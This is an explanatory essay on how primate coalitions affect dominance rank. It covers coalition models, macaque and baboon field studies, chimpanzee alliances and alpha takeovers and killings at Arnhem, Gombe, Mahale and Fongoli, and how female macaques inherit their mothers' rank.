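The rank-changing model uses the same fixed cost for every member of a coalition, but in a real attack, a male who grapples with the alpha presumably risks more than one who threatens from a few metres away. Pandit and van Schaik considered making the risk of injury higher for a coalition's lowest-ranking member and lower in larger coalitions, but they had no figure to use because the baboon studies they drew on did not report injuries from coalitions. Risk may help explain why young, low-ranking males seldom join levelling coalitions. A seriously wounded young male could miss his best breeding years, while a male past his prime has less to lose.

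Desertion can make an attack much more dangerous. If males of strength 3 and 2 attack a male of strength 4 and the weakest runs away, the remaining attacker faces an opponent who can beat him. Van Schaik and colleagues think this problem of trust may be one reason coalitions among adults are rare outside primates, carnivores, and whales and dolphins. Friendships may help partners build enough trust to attack together, and high-ranking males sometimes break up friendly contact between possible challengers. The model doesn't include any of this. It treats an alliance that has achieved its goal as one successful coalition, even if the partners had to fight many times.

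A partner may also desert after the victory. If the defeated alpha dies or leaves, the weakest male faces a stronger former partner who no longer needs him. He is safer if the old alpha stays in the group as a common rival. Times Higher Education reported that two males who had been close in the chimpanzee colony at Arnhem, in the Netherlands, became rivals after the group's leader drowned.

Even while all three males remain, no agreement between two of them is secure. If the two weaker males agree to split the benefits 60–40 in the middle male's favor, the strongest can offer the weakest 50%. The middle male, left with nothing, can then offer the strongest 60%, and the weakest can make a new offer to the middle male. Whichever pair forms, the excluded male can offer one of its members a larger share. The power index of one third measures how often each male's support is decisive, but it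 doesn't predict which pair will form or how long it will last.

Pandit and van Schaik assume that the targets of levelling coalitions never recruit help. In the 2004 model, van Schaik and colleagues consider counter-coalitions when predicting which males are likely targets, but they leave contests between two coalitions for separate models. So a feasible attack can fail if the alpha has an ally. Two challengers with a combined strength of 5 beat an alpha of strength 4, but lose if a fourth male of strength 2 defends him.

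Many of these models also assume that each animal knows how strong all the others are, but real animals may need less information. Bissonnette and colleagues found that male Barbary macaques formed coalitions with a larger strength advantage than expected by chance, but the males may have relied on simple rules based on who usually dominates whom. A macaque that joins a fight only when its partner outranks the target would often choose the winning side without estimating the coalition's combined strength.

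## Do coalitions raise males in rank?

Two males can win a fight together and gain no rank from it, because the loser may go back to dominating each of them separately the next day. To tell whether ranks change, researchers have to follow the males afterwards. Neumann and colleagues did this for 128 coalitions in two groups of wild crested macaques in Sulawesi, Indonesia. They calculated Elo scores for the males involved on the day of each coalition and every ten days for the next 120 days. Males who joined a coalition went on to score higher than expected, and the males they attacked scored lower.

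The expected score took into account a male's score on the day, his age, how often he was aggressive, the stability of the hierarchy, and the level of competition among males in his group. Without these adjustments, it might have looked as if coalition partners had caused the gains of a young male who was already rising.

All-up coalitions, in which every member ranks below the target, had the largest effect. The target's standing fell sharply if the partners' combined score was well above his own, but very little if it was below. The partners gained most when they attacked a target who looked stronger than both together.

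However, these estimates are based on only 16 all-up coalitions. Another 24 were bridging and 88 were all-down, so in 69% of coalitions every partner already outranked the target and could probably have beaten him alone. Ranks changed less after all-down coalitions, which fits the idea that they mainly help the partners keep their rank.

The effects also faded. The gap between participants and targets was widest 10 to 30 days after the coalition and then shrank toward zero, so a lasting rise would presumably take repeated coalitions. But even a few weeks at a higher rank may benefit a male in this species, because males often change groups and alphas don't hold their position for long. Higher-scoring males were more likely to sire the 19 infants conceived during the study.

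Neumann and colleagues counted a joint attack as a coalition only if the target left or fled, so their results can't show how a failed attempt harms the males who make it. Failures may be common. Neumann and colleagues note that in earlier research on Barbary macaques, many coalitions lost even though they seemed strong enough to win.

### Ties between males at Gombe

The chimpanzee research covers much longer periods, but most of it measures social bonds rather than following each coalition. In *Social bonds predict dominance trajectories in adult male chimpanzees*, Bray, Feldblum and Gilby used 37 years of records on 24 adult males at Gombe to test whether a male's bonds in one year predicted how his Elo score changed by the next. Bray (2021) gives the details of an earlier version of the analysis in *Social Relationships in Male Chimpanzees*.

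Chimpanzees travel in parties whose members keep changing, so Bray measured how often two males arrived together in parties of four or fewer. Bray's index divides the pair's joint arrivals by all arrivals by either male, counting the joint ones once. If one male arrived 40 times in a year, another arrived 30 times, and 10 of those arrivals were joint, their index is 10 / (40 + 30 − 10), or about 0.17. A pair had a strong tie if its index was above that year's average.

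Males with more strong ties tended to gain in Elo score over the following year. Each additional tie went with a change in score that was 0.16 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for age and first-year score. Males with two or fewer strong ties typically fell in score, while those with four or more typically rose. Two extra ties made somewhat more difference than being one standard deviation younger. The benefit was about the same for high-scoring and low-scoring males.

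All eight of Bray's measures based on arrivals were associated with rising scores. The association with grooming was weaker and less consistent. The best of the 16 grooming measures had an estimated effect of 0.16 standard deviations, but with an uncertainty of 0.11, the true effect could easily be close to zero. Measures that divided grooming time by the time two males spent together did not predict rising scores. Bray suggests that males may spend time together in order to groom, in which case dividing by that time removes part of the bond from the measure.

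These Elo scores come only from pant-grunts, so a joint attack could raise a male's score only if other males later pant-grunted to him. This makes the result more convincing than if the attacks themselves had counted as wins. But a male's score often rose without him overtaking anyone. The yearly change in a male's score had a correlation of only 0.48 with the change in his place in the order. Bray and colleagues think coalitions are the most likely link between bonds and rank, but they did not test this or adjust for size or health.

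### Partners who do not support each other

Gilby, Brent and colleagues (2013) studied coalitions directly in *Fitness benefits of coalitionary aggression in male chimpanzees*, using 14 years of records from Gombe. Males who held a particular position in the network of coalitions were more likely to rise in rank. They were also more likely to sire offspring than other males of similar rank.

The position is called betweenness, and it measures how often a male lies on the shortest chain of coalition partners connecting two others. Suppose one chimpanzee forms coalitions with three males who never form coalitions with each other. Any chain connecting two of those three has to pass through him, so he connects all three pairs. If two of his partners start supporting each other directly, he connects only two pairs, though he still has three partners.

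According to *Male chimpanzees choose their allies carefully* (2012), a summary from the journal's publisher, only betweenness, of four measures of coalition behaviour, predicted both rising in rank and siring offspring. The only non-alpha males to sire offspring were those with the highest betweenness. One explanation is that a male whom two rivals both want as a partner can bargain by threatening to withdraw his support from either, whereas a male whose partners also support each other is easier to do without.

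Gilby and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may know which other males support each other and choose partners accordingly. That would be evidence that social intelligence helps a male rise, but a male could reach the same position without this knowledge. *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees*, a later study at Gombe, found that males with more strong ties also had higher betweenness. A male who simply befriends as many others as possible will tend to have some friends who don't support each other. The researchers prefer this simpler explanation, partly because a male's betweenness also depends on what his partners do with other males.

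Two analyses of the same community differ on how much social bonds matter. Feldblum (2017), in *The Social and Reproductive Behavior of Male Chimpanzees in Gombe National Park*, divided the years from 1990 to 2011 into two-year periods and adjusted for age and current rank. Changes in rank were associated with betweenness in the coalition network but only weakly with social bonds. Low-ranking males who groomed others a lot also tended to rise. Grooming effort strongly predicted who sired offspring, but bonds and betweenness did not. Feldblum concluded that bonds did not increase reproductive success in male chimpanzees.

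Four years later, Feldblum and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Strong ties, measured by joint arrivals, predicted siring, but none of their grooming measures did. The two studies covered different periods and used different measures, so it is hard to know which difference reversed the result. The link between betweenness and rising in rank is better supported, because both Gilby and Feldblum found it. However, their records come from the same community, so the second finding does not independently confirm the first.

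### More offspring without a higher rank

The later analysis also shows that allies can help a male sire offspring even if he never rises in rank. It covered 56 offspring whose fathers the researchers had identified from DNA. A male with one standard deviation more strong ties had 63% higher odds of siring a given infant, after adjustments for his age, his rank and how closely he was related to the mother. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 123%. The community had about 12 males old enough to breed, so the average male's chance of siring a given infant was about 8%, and 63% higher odds would raise that to about 13%.

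The link remained when the researchers adjusted for the total time a male spent in company, so it did not arise just because sociable males met more females. Among non-alpha males, a strong bond with the alpha was associated with a further 44% increase in the odds. A strong bond with the second-ranking male had no detectable effect. This difference is consistent with earlier research suggesting that alpha chimpanzees let their supporters mate more often.

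Below alpha, rank made little difference to how many offspring a male sired. Alphas sired 20% of the offspring, while males at each rank from second to tenth sired roughly 7% to 10%. Among males other than alphas, higher-ranking males had only 9% higher odds of siring, and that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A male who used allies to climb from eighth to fourth might therefore gain few offspring from the move. The climb could still benefit him later, since 12 of the 36 males who survived to age 16 in this community became alpha at some point.

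### Macaques far from their relatives

Male Assamese macaques, unlike male chimpanzees, leave the group they were born in, but *Social Bonds Enhance Reproductive Success in Male Macaques* (Schülke, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2010) found that they also form strong bonds with particular males. Males with stronger bonds formed more coalitions. Coalitions predicted higher rank later, and rank influenced how many offspring a male sired. This is the most complete evidence from a single population for the whole sequence from friendly contact to offspring.

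Male Barbary macaques interact differently in and out of the mating season, so researchers can investigate whether bonds lead to coalitions by measuring friendly contact before intense competition begins. *Social bonds predict future cooperation in male Barbary macaques, Macaca sylvanus* (2011) did this with 1,377 hours of observation on 23 males in a large enclosure at Affenberg Salem in Germany. Bonds predicted later cooperation, which supports the first step in the sequence but does not show that the partners rose in rank.

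Rathke, Berghänel and colleagues (2017), in *Age-dependent change of coalitionary strategy in male Barbary macaques*, studied the same population over three mating seasons, in 2006, 2008 and 2014. In each season, males aged 14 or older formed more coalitions than males aged 5 to 13, and their median was three to ten times as high. Competitive ability in these macaques declines steadily after about 14, so the males who formed the most coalitions were generally past their physical best.

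Older males might differ from younger ones for reasons other than age, such as having grown up in a different period. Rathke and colleagues therefore followed five males who passed the age of 14 between 2008 and 2014. All five took part in a larger share of the group's coalitions in 2014 than in 2008, and the typical share more than doubled. If increases and decreases were equally likely, all five would increase about 3% of the time. The sample is tiny, and the enclosure held many more old males than a wild group normally does, which gave each old male more possible partners.

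### Winning matings without winning rank

In savanna baboons, too, older males form most levelling coalitions, which drive a rival away from a fertile female without taking his rank. Rathke and colleagues cite studies of baboons and macaques in which older males together defeated a younger, more dominant male.

Rathke and colleagues also cite research showing that paternity is spread more evenly among males when their ages vary more. Coalitions could explain that pattern, but so could anything else that stops young males from guarding every fertile female.

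Even here, coalitions don't help every male. In three baboon groups observed by Noë and Sluijter, low-ranking males seldom joined coalitions, apparently because they could not form effective ones. A male near the bottom of the hierarchy may add too little to be a useful partner, unlike an older male who has lost some of his strength.

Guinea baboons show that allies need not bring males reproductive success. *Male–male social bonding, coalitionary support and reproductive success in wild Guinea baboons* (Dal Pesco, Trede and colleagues, 2022) reports 290 coalitions of two males against one, recorded over almost four years in Senegal. Closely bonded males supported each other far more often. But males with stronger bonds did not have more females or sire more offspring, and males who spent less time with other males did better.

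Male Guinea baboons have no clear rank order, so coalitions can't help them climb one. They also show little aggression, and females have a good deal of say in which males they live with. Less sociable males had more offspring, but this may be because having several females reduces the time a male spends with other males. Dal Pesco and colleagues note that bonds could still help a male keep his females for longer, which a four-year study might miss.

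### Does rank attract allies?

High-ranking males might have more allies because other males want to be on the winning side. In *Competitive ability determines coalition participation and partner selection during maturation* (2020), Enigk, Emery Thompson and colleagues examined this in the Kanyawara chimpanzees of Uganda. They recorded 1,517 coalitions over 12 years and followed 18 males aged 5 to 25.

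They compared four predictors of how often a maturing male joined a coalition: age, rank, testosterone and muscle mass, which they estimated from urine. They also adjusted for how often he was aggressive on his own. Of the four, the best statistical model included only rank. A male one standard deviation higher in rank joined coalitions about twice as often, while the other three predictors added almost nothing. Males who were more muscular than others of the same rank were no more likely to form coalitions.

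Adolescents had the most to gain from a strong partner, but they rarely got one. They formed coalitions mainly with males close to their own rank. When an adolescent and an adult fought on the same side, the adolescent had usually joined the adult. A male was more likely to join adults than to have adults join him until after his early twenties, around the age when males at Gombe reach their highest rank.

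The adolescents took part in 395 joint vocal displays, in which two or more males give loud, long-distance calls together, compared with 178 coalitions. Their display partners ranked further from them than their coalition partners did. Calling with a high-ranking male is a low-risk way to keep company with him and may help to build a bond, though Enigk and colleagues did not test whether it led to support in later fights.

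Higher-ranking males also attract support among Tibetan macaques. For *Social Rank or Social Bonds*, Tai, Chen and colleagues (2022) watched 11 males in one group in China for three months and recorded 93 occasions when a male intervened in a fight between two others. The intervening male tended to help whichever fighter ranked higher and whichever he spent more time near. Each preference held when the researchers adjusted for the other.

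Tai and colleagues also report that a bond mattered more when the male seeking help ranked lower. If so, friendship could partly make up for low rank. But the evidence is weak, because a pattern at least that strong would appear by chance about 10% of the time even if rank made no difference to the value of a bond. The study was also too short to show whether any of this support changed the males' ranks.

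Poor health can reduce both a male's rank and his number of allies. One male at Kanyawara, MX, had lost both feet to snares. He was often alone, ranked unusually low for his age and never properly entered the adult hierarchy. In ten years he took part in only 11 coalitions, six of them with his mother. Enigk and colleagues left him out of their analysis because of his severe injuries. Less obvious illnesses and injuries could affect other males in the same way, and a researcher who missed these health problems might conclude that those males ranked low because they lacked allies.

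### Which came first?

If allies raise a male's rank, he should have them before he rises. Watts (2018), in *Male dominance relationships in an extremely large chimpanzee community at Ngogo*, found some evidence of this. Males who often joined coalitions as young adults in their early twenties, and whose partners were well connected, tended to reach higher peak ranks later in life. Males at Ngogo reach their highest ranks later than males elsewhere, so many years could pass between these early coalitions and a male's peak rank.

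Watts warns that the direction of cause and effect is still unclear and that the influence of body size remains to be studied. A strong, healthy male of 22 might attract coalition partners and reach a high rank because of his strength. His coalitions would then predict his later rank even if they did nothing to raise it.

In Science Codex's *For macaques, male bonding is a political move*, Schülke and Ostner argue that friendship among the male Assamese macaques they studied predicts later success, while "success does not make for future friendships." This is good evidence against the idea that males gather around whoever has already risen. It does not rule out the possibility that good health causes both friendship and success, because a healthy male could make friends this year and rise in rank next year.

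Because Elo scores lag, other males may notice that a young chimpanzee is getting stronger and start to seek him out months before his score rises. His new friends would then appear to have come before his success, even though they were responding to it. Adjusting for his score in the previous year, as Bray did, can't fully solve this. Bonds at Gombe also last about two years on average, and some last as long as 13, so a bond that predicts next year's rise may have resulted from an earlier rise.

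Allies and rank probably strengthen each other. A male who has risen a little attracts better partners, and their help lets him rise further or keep his place. That would explain why coalitions predict later rank in several species and why high-ranking males at Kanyawara join more coalitions. It would also make the first rise in rank the hardest for a weak male, because he has little to offer a partner before it.

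Some ties between males form too early for rank to have caused them, since an infant has no rank to attract a partner and his mother largely decides whose company he keeps. Bray found that males who spent more time around particular adult males while growing up were more likely to associate and groom with those males as adults. Ties with other young males did not last in the same way. Bray did not test whether the lasting ties helped a male rise in rank.

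Brothers might offer a better test. The strongest bonds at Gombe were between maternal brothers close in age, and a male has no control over whether he has such a brother. If males who had one rose higher than others of the same size and age, it would be hard to argue that their rank had attracted the ally. But a mother healthy enough to raise two sons close together might also raise stronger sons, which could complicate the comparison.

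## How have individual chimpanzees reached the top without being the strongest?

Long-term records show that males with allies tend to rise, but detailed histories of individual chimpanzees are more likely to show how a particular male got past a stronger one. The fullest history comes from a colony at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, where the primatologist Frans de Waal and his students followed three rival males for six years. De Waal told the first part of the story in a book for general readers, *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982). *The Brutal Elimination of a Rival Among Captive Male Chimpanzees* (de Waal, 1986) continues it up to the death of one of the males and adds counts of their matings, greetings and support for each other.

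### Yeroen, Luit and Nikkie at Arnhem

The captive colony had four adult males, nine adult females and at least ten younger animals. Yeroen, the oldest male, was alpha at first. In the summer of 1976 the second-ranking male, Luit, stopped pant-grunting to him and began to challenge him with noisy displays. All the adult females helped Yeroen. A much younger male, Nikkie, helped Luit by confronting the females, but never attacked Yeroen himself. After several months Yeroen submitted to Luit, and later to Nikkie as well.

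After Yeroen lost his rank, the two males above him, Luit and Nikkie, competed every day to sit and groom with him, and each tried to keep the other away. About a year after his defeat, Yeroen joined Nikkie against Luit. By then almost all the females supported Luit, but their support wasn't enough against two adult males fighting together. Luit's reign ended in 1977, and Nikkie became alpha.

De Waal judged that Luit was clearly stronger than Yeroen and at least as strong as Nikkie. Nikkie therefore reached the top without a clear advantage in strength, and he could stay there only with Yeroen's help. De Waal explains Yeroen's choice of Nikkie over Luit by the principle that "strength is weakness", since Luit's strength gave him less need to share with Yeroen.

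Yeroen got a lot in return. In 1978, Nikkie's first year as alpha, Yeroen mated nearly twice as often as either Nikkie or Luit. He enlisted Luit's help to keep Nikkie away from fertile females, and Nikkie's help to keep Luit away. Yeroen also received more pant-grunts from females and young animals than any other male, except while Luit was alpha, even though he himself pant-grunted to Nikkie.

De Waal takes the greetings as a sign that Yeroen still ran the group behind the scenes. They may partly reflect habit, because the females had greeted Yeroen as alpha before 1976. Habit is a weaker explanation for his matings, which also show how much his position depended on a division between Luit and Nikkie. Late in 1978 both males stopped supporting Yeroen against each other, and over the following year each mated more often than he did.

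### The coalition breaks

In the summer of 1980 Nikkie and Yeroen fell out. On 4 July Luit began to climb a tree toward a fertile female. Yeroen screamed at him and held out a hand to Nikkie for support, but Nikkie walked away. Yeroen jumped on Nikkie from behind and bit him in the back. Two nights later the males fought in their sleeping cages. Nobody saw the fight, but in the morning Nikkie and Yeroen both had badly bitten fingers and toes, while Luit had a single scratch. Luit was now alpha, and Nikkie looked small and dejected.

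Luit can't have become much stronger overnight. De Waal thought he couldn't have beaten both Nikkie and Yeroen by himself, and concluded that he had risen by default. The counts support this. Before the fight, when Nikkie or Yeroen intervened in the other's conflicts, he supported his partner about five times as often as he opposed him. The two sat within two metres of each other in 53% of samples. Both measures fell significantly during Luit's reign, though the coalition didn't break up completely.

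Luit was alpha for only ten weeks. He seemed nervous and performed just one of the 19 recorded matings. Nikkie sometimes grovelled in the dust before him. Yeroen gave Luit only a few soft pant-grunts, kept trying to sit and groom with Nikkie, and followed the other two, screaming, whenever they walked together. The staff wanted the males to sleep apart, but whenever Nikkie entered a cage with either Luit or Yeroen, the male left out became so agitated that the keeper struggled to separate them. After about seven weeks the staff let the males choose whether to sleep apart.

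During the night of 12 September, Luit lost several toes and both testicles in a second fight, and he died the next evening after more than three hours of surgery. Nikkie had no injuries and Yeroen had only superficial ones. De Waal argues that such a one-sided result against a strong male required close cooperation between the other two. Some vets suggested instead that they had surprised Luit asleep and paralysed him with a blow or bite to the testicles, but the blood on the floor, walls and wire roof suggests a long struggle.

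When the survivors rejoined the group that morning, Puist, a high-ranking female and Luit's main female ally, chased Nikkie up a tree and kept him there by herself for at least ten minutes. Nikkie still became alpha again. Yeroen resumed pant-grunting to him in October, and Nikkie went on to take nearly all the matings.

The events of summer 1980 are stronger evidence for the power of coalitions than Nikkie's original rise. A young male who overtakes an older one may simply have grown stronger. In July 1980, the same three adults were living in the same place, and the visible change was in the relationship between two of them.

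Nikkie's second reign also ended when Yeroen changed partners. According to Times Higher Education, Yeroen and the fourth male, Dandy, banded together against him in 1984. Nikkie tried to escape by jumping off the island and drowned in the moat. Newspapers called his death a suicide, but de Waal thought panic was more likely.

### Changing sides at Mahale

In 1983, Toshisada Nishida described a similar contest among wild chimpanzees in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains. The group had 27 members, only three of them adult males. The second-ranking male attacked the alpha and took his place with the help of the third, who had earlier supported the alpha. The deposed male had been the only one to mate, and he lost that right completely.

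Nishida called the third male's changes of side "allegiance fickleness". Neither rival could be sure of winning without him, so he had considerable power despite ranking lowest. As de Waal notes, this older male used a strategy much like the one that had given Yeroen access to fertile females. Nishida suggested that natural selection might favour social intelligence because it helps males use such strategies. The small number of males probably mattered too, because in a group with ten, an alpha whose supporter deserted him might have found another.

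Kalunde, a male in a larger group at Mahale, managed something similar for much longer. In 1991 he led the overthrow of Ntologi, a long-serving alpha, then held the top position by playing the next two males, Shike and Nsaba, off against each other. If he sided with one, the other didn't dare challenge him. This worked only while he had two rivals. Shike fell fatally ill that December, and Ntologi, who had been living mostly alone, came back and became alpha again.

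Kalunde became alpha again in 1996 and 1997, after Nsaba disappeared. In 2011, at about 48, he still ranked sixth of ten males, above four aged 16 to 30. *Death of the alpha* (Kaburu, Inoue and Newton-Fisher, 2013) attributes this to the same fickleness, since he had repeatedly supported alphas and then turned against them. At the time, Kalunde also gave 73% of his grooming to the three highest-ranking males.

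### Noise, grooming and a brother at Gombe

At Gombe, a male called Mike reached the top with little help from partners. Goodall reported that in 1963 he ranked near the bottom of the adult males. He began charging at other males while banging empty kerosene cans from her camp along the ground in front of him. They fled from the noise, and some came back to pant-grunt to him. In 1964 he displaced the alpha, Goliath, mostly through displays rather than fighting, and he stayed alpha for about six years. A larger and more aggressive male, Humphrey, eventually defeated him.

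Other males could have picked up the same cans, but Mike seems to have discovered a use for them that the others missed. He could have learned it by trial and error, without planning, if he knocked over a can by accident, saw his rivals run and did it again. Goodall's team eventually hid the cans, but Mike stayed alpha without them. That fits other evidence that animals keep yielding to an opponent who has beaten them, without testing him again.

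In 2009 Foster and colleagues compared the grooming of three later alphas at Gombe. Frodo weighed up to 51.2 kg, Freud 44.8 kg and Wilkie 37 kg, less than the median adult male there. Wilkie spent the most time grooming others, while Frodo seldom groomed anyone. Each male groomed at much the same rate before, during and after his time as alpha, so holding the position didn't cause the differences.

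Foster and colleagues suggested that a big male can intimidate others into submitting, while a small one needs their goodwill. The comparison fits that idea, but three males are too few to establish it. Wilkie may have groomed a lot because of his temperament or upbringing, whatever his size.

Large males at Gombe also had trouble facing more than one rival at once. The Leakey Foundation's *how infighting turns toxic for chimpanzees* quotes Pusey on Humphrey, who was known for attacking others and throwing rocks. He could intimidate two rivals, Charlie and Hugh, separately, but tended to keep out of the way when they were together. Frodo lost his rank when several males attacked him. His mother defended him and received minor wounds (Wrangham, 2021, *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*).

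Figan was the alpha male in the mid-1970s, but as a youngster he lacked confidence and rushed to others for reassurance whenever there was tension. Freymann (2015), in *The Famous Chimps of Gombe*, a profile for the Jane Goodall Institute, credits his rise partly to a talent for manipulating and fooling others. *Fifty-day observation of a free-ranging adult male chimpanzee* (1977), based on 563 hours of observation over 50 consecutive days in 1974, reports that Figan and his older brother cooperated. Freymann adds that the two had become distant after Figan overtook his brother, so Figan had to repair the relationship. Figan's history alone can't show whether his skill at manipulation or his brother's support mattered more to his rank.

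### When a group kills its alpha

An alpha who loses the support of other males can be killed. Pimu, the alpha of the larger Mahale group since 2007, was 23 when four males killed him on 2 October 2011. The hierarchy had been stable for the previous two months, and Kaburu and colleagues found no clear sign that anyone was about to challenge him.

The killing began during a grooming session, when Pimu suddenly bit the second-ranking male, Primus, on the hand. Primus bit him in the face. They fought for at least 35 seconds and wounded each other badly. Primus then ran toward the other males and screamed for support. Four of them charged at Pimu, including Kalunde and Alofu, whom Pimu had deposed as alpha four years earlier.

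Two other males threatened the attackers and tried to help Pimu. Kalunde stretched out an arm to Alofu, the usual way to ask for support, and Alofu pushed the two defenders back while the others beat Pimu. During a lull, Pimu pant-grunted to Alofu. The four males attacked again anyway, and Kalunde struck Pimu on the back of the head with a large stone. Pimu died about two and a half hours after the attack began, and Alofu became alpha.

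Pimu had good relationships by most measures. The three males he groomed and associated with most were Alofu, Kalunde and a male called Bonobo, and all three helped kill him. He had also been Kalunde's main supporter in conflicts with other males. Grooming partners may still compete for rank, so a count of Pimu's social bonds a month before the killing would probably have made him look more secure than he was.

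At Fongoli, in Senegal, a former alpha called Foudouko spent years in exile before males of his own community apparently killed him. Pruetz, Boyer Ontl and colleagues (2017), in *Intragroup Lethal Aggression in West African Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus)*, report that he was alpha from at least early 2005, probably while still in his late teens. Around the end of September 2007, his frequent coalition partner, MM, broke or dislocated a hip or thigh bone. Foudouko lost the alpha position at about the same time, and the third-ranking male took his place. By the following March, most or all of the adult males appeared to be chasing Foudouko away from one of the few dry-season water sources.

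Foudouko then lived mostly alone for over five years. Late in 2012 he began to spend more time with the group, mostly with MM, who had recovered and ranked second again. MM's brother, now alpha, was friendly to Foudouko too, but several lower-ranking males still chased him. On the night of 14 June 2013, researchers in camp heard screams and fast-moving calls, and in the morning an assistant found Foudouko's body. Nobody saw the attack. Pruetz and colleagues infer that several males held and beat him, because he had bites on his hands and feet like those of other victims of gang attacks.

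Ntologi may have died in the same way. He regained the top position at Mahale after about nine months away, held it for several more years and lost it again. In 1995 researchers found him in a coma, and he never recovered. Nishida suspected that the new alpha and other males had attacked him as a gang, in revenge for his 15 years of domination, but Wrangham notes that it isn't certain that chimpanzees killed him.

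Pimu's death shows that a male in his prime, with two others trying to defend him, can't withstand four attackers. But such killings are rare. A survey that Pruetz and colleagues cite found nine killings of weaned animals by their own community in 426 years of observation. Wrangham reviewed 13 severe gang attacks within chimpanzee communities, including those on Pimu and Foudouko. The alpha was clearly involved in ten of them, winning seven and losing three, so the attackers aren't usually weaker males bringing down a bully. The male who led the gang always became or remained alpha.

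So an alpha depends on the tolerance of other males, but if he has it, he can turn them against a rival. Wrangham also found little evidence that males who attacked within their own community planned ahead, whereas males raiding a neighbouring territory go quiet, listen and stalk their victims. In four of the five attacks within a community that observers saw from the start, the victim had walked up to his attackers. The exception was Pimu's death, and even there Alofu seems to have taken advantage of a fight between two other males.

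### How much these histories can prove

Nikkie's case shows that a male can become alpha over a rival at least as strong as himself, and Wilkie's shows that a male below median weight can do it. Neither case shows how often this happens, because researchers write up the takeovers that surprise them, and nobody has counted the small males who groomed widely or made noisy displays and still ranked low.

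Strength is also uncertain in most of these stories. Researchers weighed the Gombe alphas, but no one measured Mike or Goliath when Mike took over, and de Waal judged Luit stronger than Yeroen from watching them. The best cases avoid this problem because a male's rank changed while his body presumably did not. Luit rose within days of the break between his rivals, Foudouko fell at around the time MM was hurt, and Kalunde lost his position once Shike was ill. Each of these could still be a coincidence. Pruetz and colleagues don't know exactly when Foudouko lost his rank relative to MM's injury, and they have less data on his years as alpha than on later alphas.

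Captivity also affected events at Arnhem. A wild male in Luit's position might have kept away from the others for a while, as Ntologi did. De Waal accepts that the night cages made the killing possible, but he doubts that crowding caused it, because the males had slept there for nearly 800 nights without such fights and did not have to share a cage. He also points out that wild males are in a sense captives of their own group, since neighbouring males may kill them if they leave. However, wild males need each other to defend their territory, so they have a reason for restraint that the Arnhem males lacked.

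The cans Mike used at Gombe came from people too, and Goodall's team used bananas to attract chimpanzees to the camp. This probably brought males together more often than usual and gave Mike a regular audience. His rise was still real, but he could hardly have risen the same way in an undisturbed forest.

The motive is usually the weakest part of these accounts. De Waal thought that Yeroen had made Nikkie alpha under a "deal" in which he expected matings in return, that he monitored the deal closely, and that he ended the coalition when Nikkie broke the deal. But Yeroen's matings had already declined by the end of 1978, and the coalition was as strong as ever in early 1980. If he was monitoring the deal closely, it is odd that he waited a year and a half. Perhaps he still got enough from the arrangement to put up with it, or perhaps he simply lashed out one afternoon when Nikkie refused to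 help him.

De Waal's descriptions of the attack became more confident over time. In 1986 he wrote that there was no way of knowing whether the two males had meant to eliminate Luit or had attacked in blind frustration. Heller's *Machiavellian prototypical political propensities* quotes a later passage in which de Waal calls Yeroen a murderer and says he is sure that Yeroen was behind the attack, with Nikkie as his pawn. Since nobody saw the attack, the more cautious version is easier to defend.

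On a page at Emory University, de Waal recalls that he felt he was risking his career when he attributed Machiavellian tactics to animals, because he had been trained to avoid any talk of their intentions. He argues that when two closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to explain their behaviour in the same way. That is a fair reason to take the idea of chimpanzee strategy seriously. But people also form and break alliances out of anger, habit or fear, so similar behaviour doesn't have to mean that a chimpanzee has a long-term plan.

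### Tactics that appear at more than one site

Yeroen changed sides between two stronger rivals in a zoo, and Kalunde and the male in Nishida's smaller group did the same in the wild. Since the tactic appeared in several places, it is less likely to be one animal's quirk or one observer's interpretation. It is also easy to verify, because observers can record which male a chimpanzee supports in each fight without guessing why.

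All three males were past their prime for at least part of the time. They might have needed years of experience to form coalitions well, or they might have had no better option once they could no longer win alone. Older male macaques and baboons also form more coalitions than younger ones, which fits either explanation.

It is also common for a male to rely heavily on one partner, as Nikkie did on Yeroen, Foudouko on MM, and Figan on his brother. The partner's support can take him to the top quickly, but he may fall just as quickly if the partner is injured or turns against him. Kalunde's method of balancing two rivals carried a different risk, since it failed when one of them died.

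Many males also take their chance when an alpha is weakened or alone. Alofu attacked Pimu within minutes of a fight that had left Pimu wounded. At Fongoli, the third-ranking male became alpha around the time that Foudouko's partner was out of action. To take such a chance, a male must notice that another's situation has changed, but he need not have caused the change.

Male chimpanzees' attempts to keep rivals away from possible supporters are well documented at Arnhem. Luit and Nikkie each tried to stop the other from grooming with Yeroen, and later Nikkie and Yeroen often separated Luit from high-ranking females. Grooming to win support is harder to assess because males everywhere groom each other. Only the comparison of Wilkie with his larger successors suggests that a small male may groom more to make up for his size. Noisy displays are just as widespread, and Luit's challenge to Yeroen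 began with them, but Mike was unusual in regularly using cans to intimidate his superiors.

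## How do females outrank stronger animals?

Male chimpanzees have to win their allies and can lose them in an afternoon, as Nikkie lost Yeroen. A female macaque has her mother and sisters as allies from birth. Their support lets her dominate adult females before she is fully grown, even though those females could beat her one-on-one.

### How a daughter gets her mother's rank

A macaque group contains several matrilines, which are families related through their mothers. Usually every female in one matriline outranks every female in the next. Within a matriline, a daughter ranks just below her mother, and a younger sister often ranks above an older one. *Maternal Inheritance of Rank* attributes this order mainly to social influences during development, not to genes. An infant first dominates infants whose mothers rank below her own, probably because her mother intervenes in their disputes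 and she learns from her mother. As an older juvenile, she starts to target older females from lower-ranking families.

Suppose a juvenile has a fighting strength of 2, her mother 5, and an adult from a lower-ranking family 4. The juvenile loses to the adult on her own but wins 7 to 4 with her mother's help. After several defeats, the adult may give way to the juvenile before the mother arrives. Chapais and Larose (1988), in *Experimental rank reversals among peers in Macaca fuscata*, say a female has acquired rank over another once she shows all the aggression between them and the other shows all the submission.

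If the adult's sister also has a strength of 4 and joins in, the two sisters win by 8 to 7. A daughter's high rank therefore depends on how many relatives she has and whether they help. Rhesus macaque females help relatives in fights more than non-relatives, and close relatives more than distant ones. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* suggests that a matriline of mostly distant relatives may form fewer alliances and so have a less secure rank.

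The pattern can be very regular. *Mothers Make a Difference* studied 55 mother-offspring pairs of rhesus macaques and predicted each young animal's rank from its mother's rank and its birth order. Observed conflicts showed that all but two of the young animals reached the predicted rank. *Dominance Rank Order of Adult Female Japanese Monkeys* (Takahata, 1988) examined 62 adult females in a troop of Japanese macaques at Arashiyama and found that relatives tended to follow the same rules, but exceptions were not rare.

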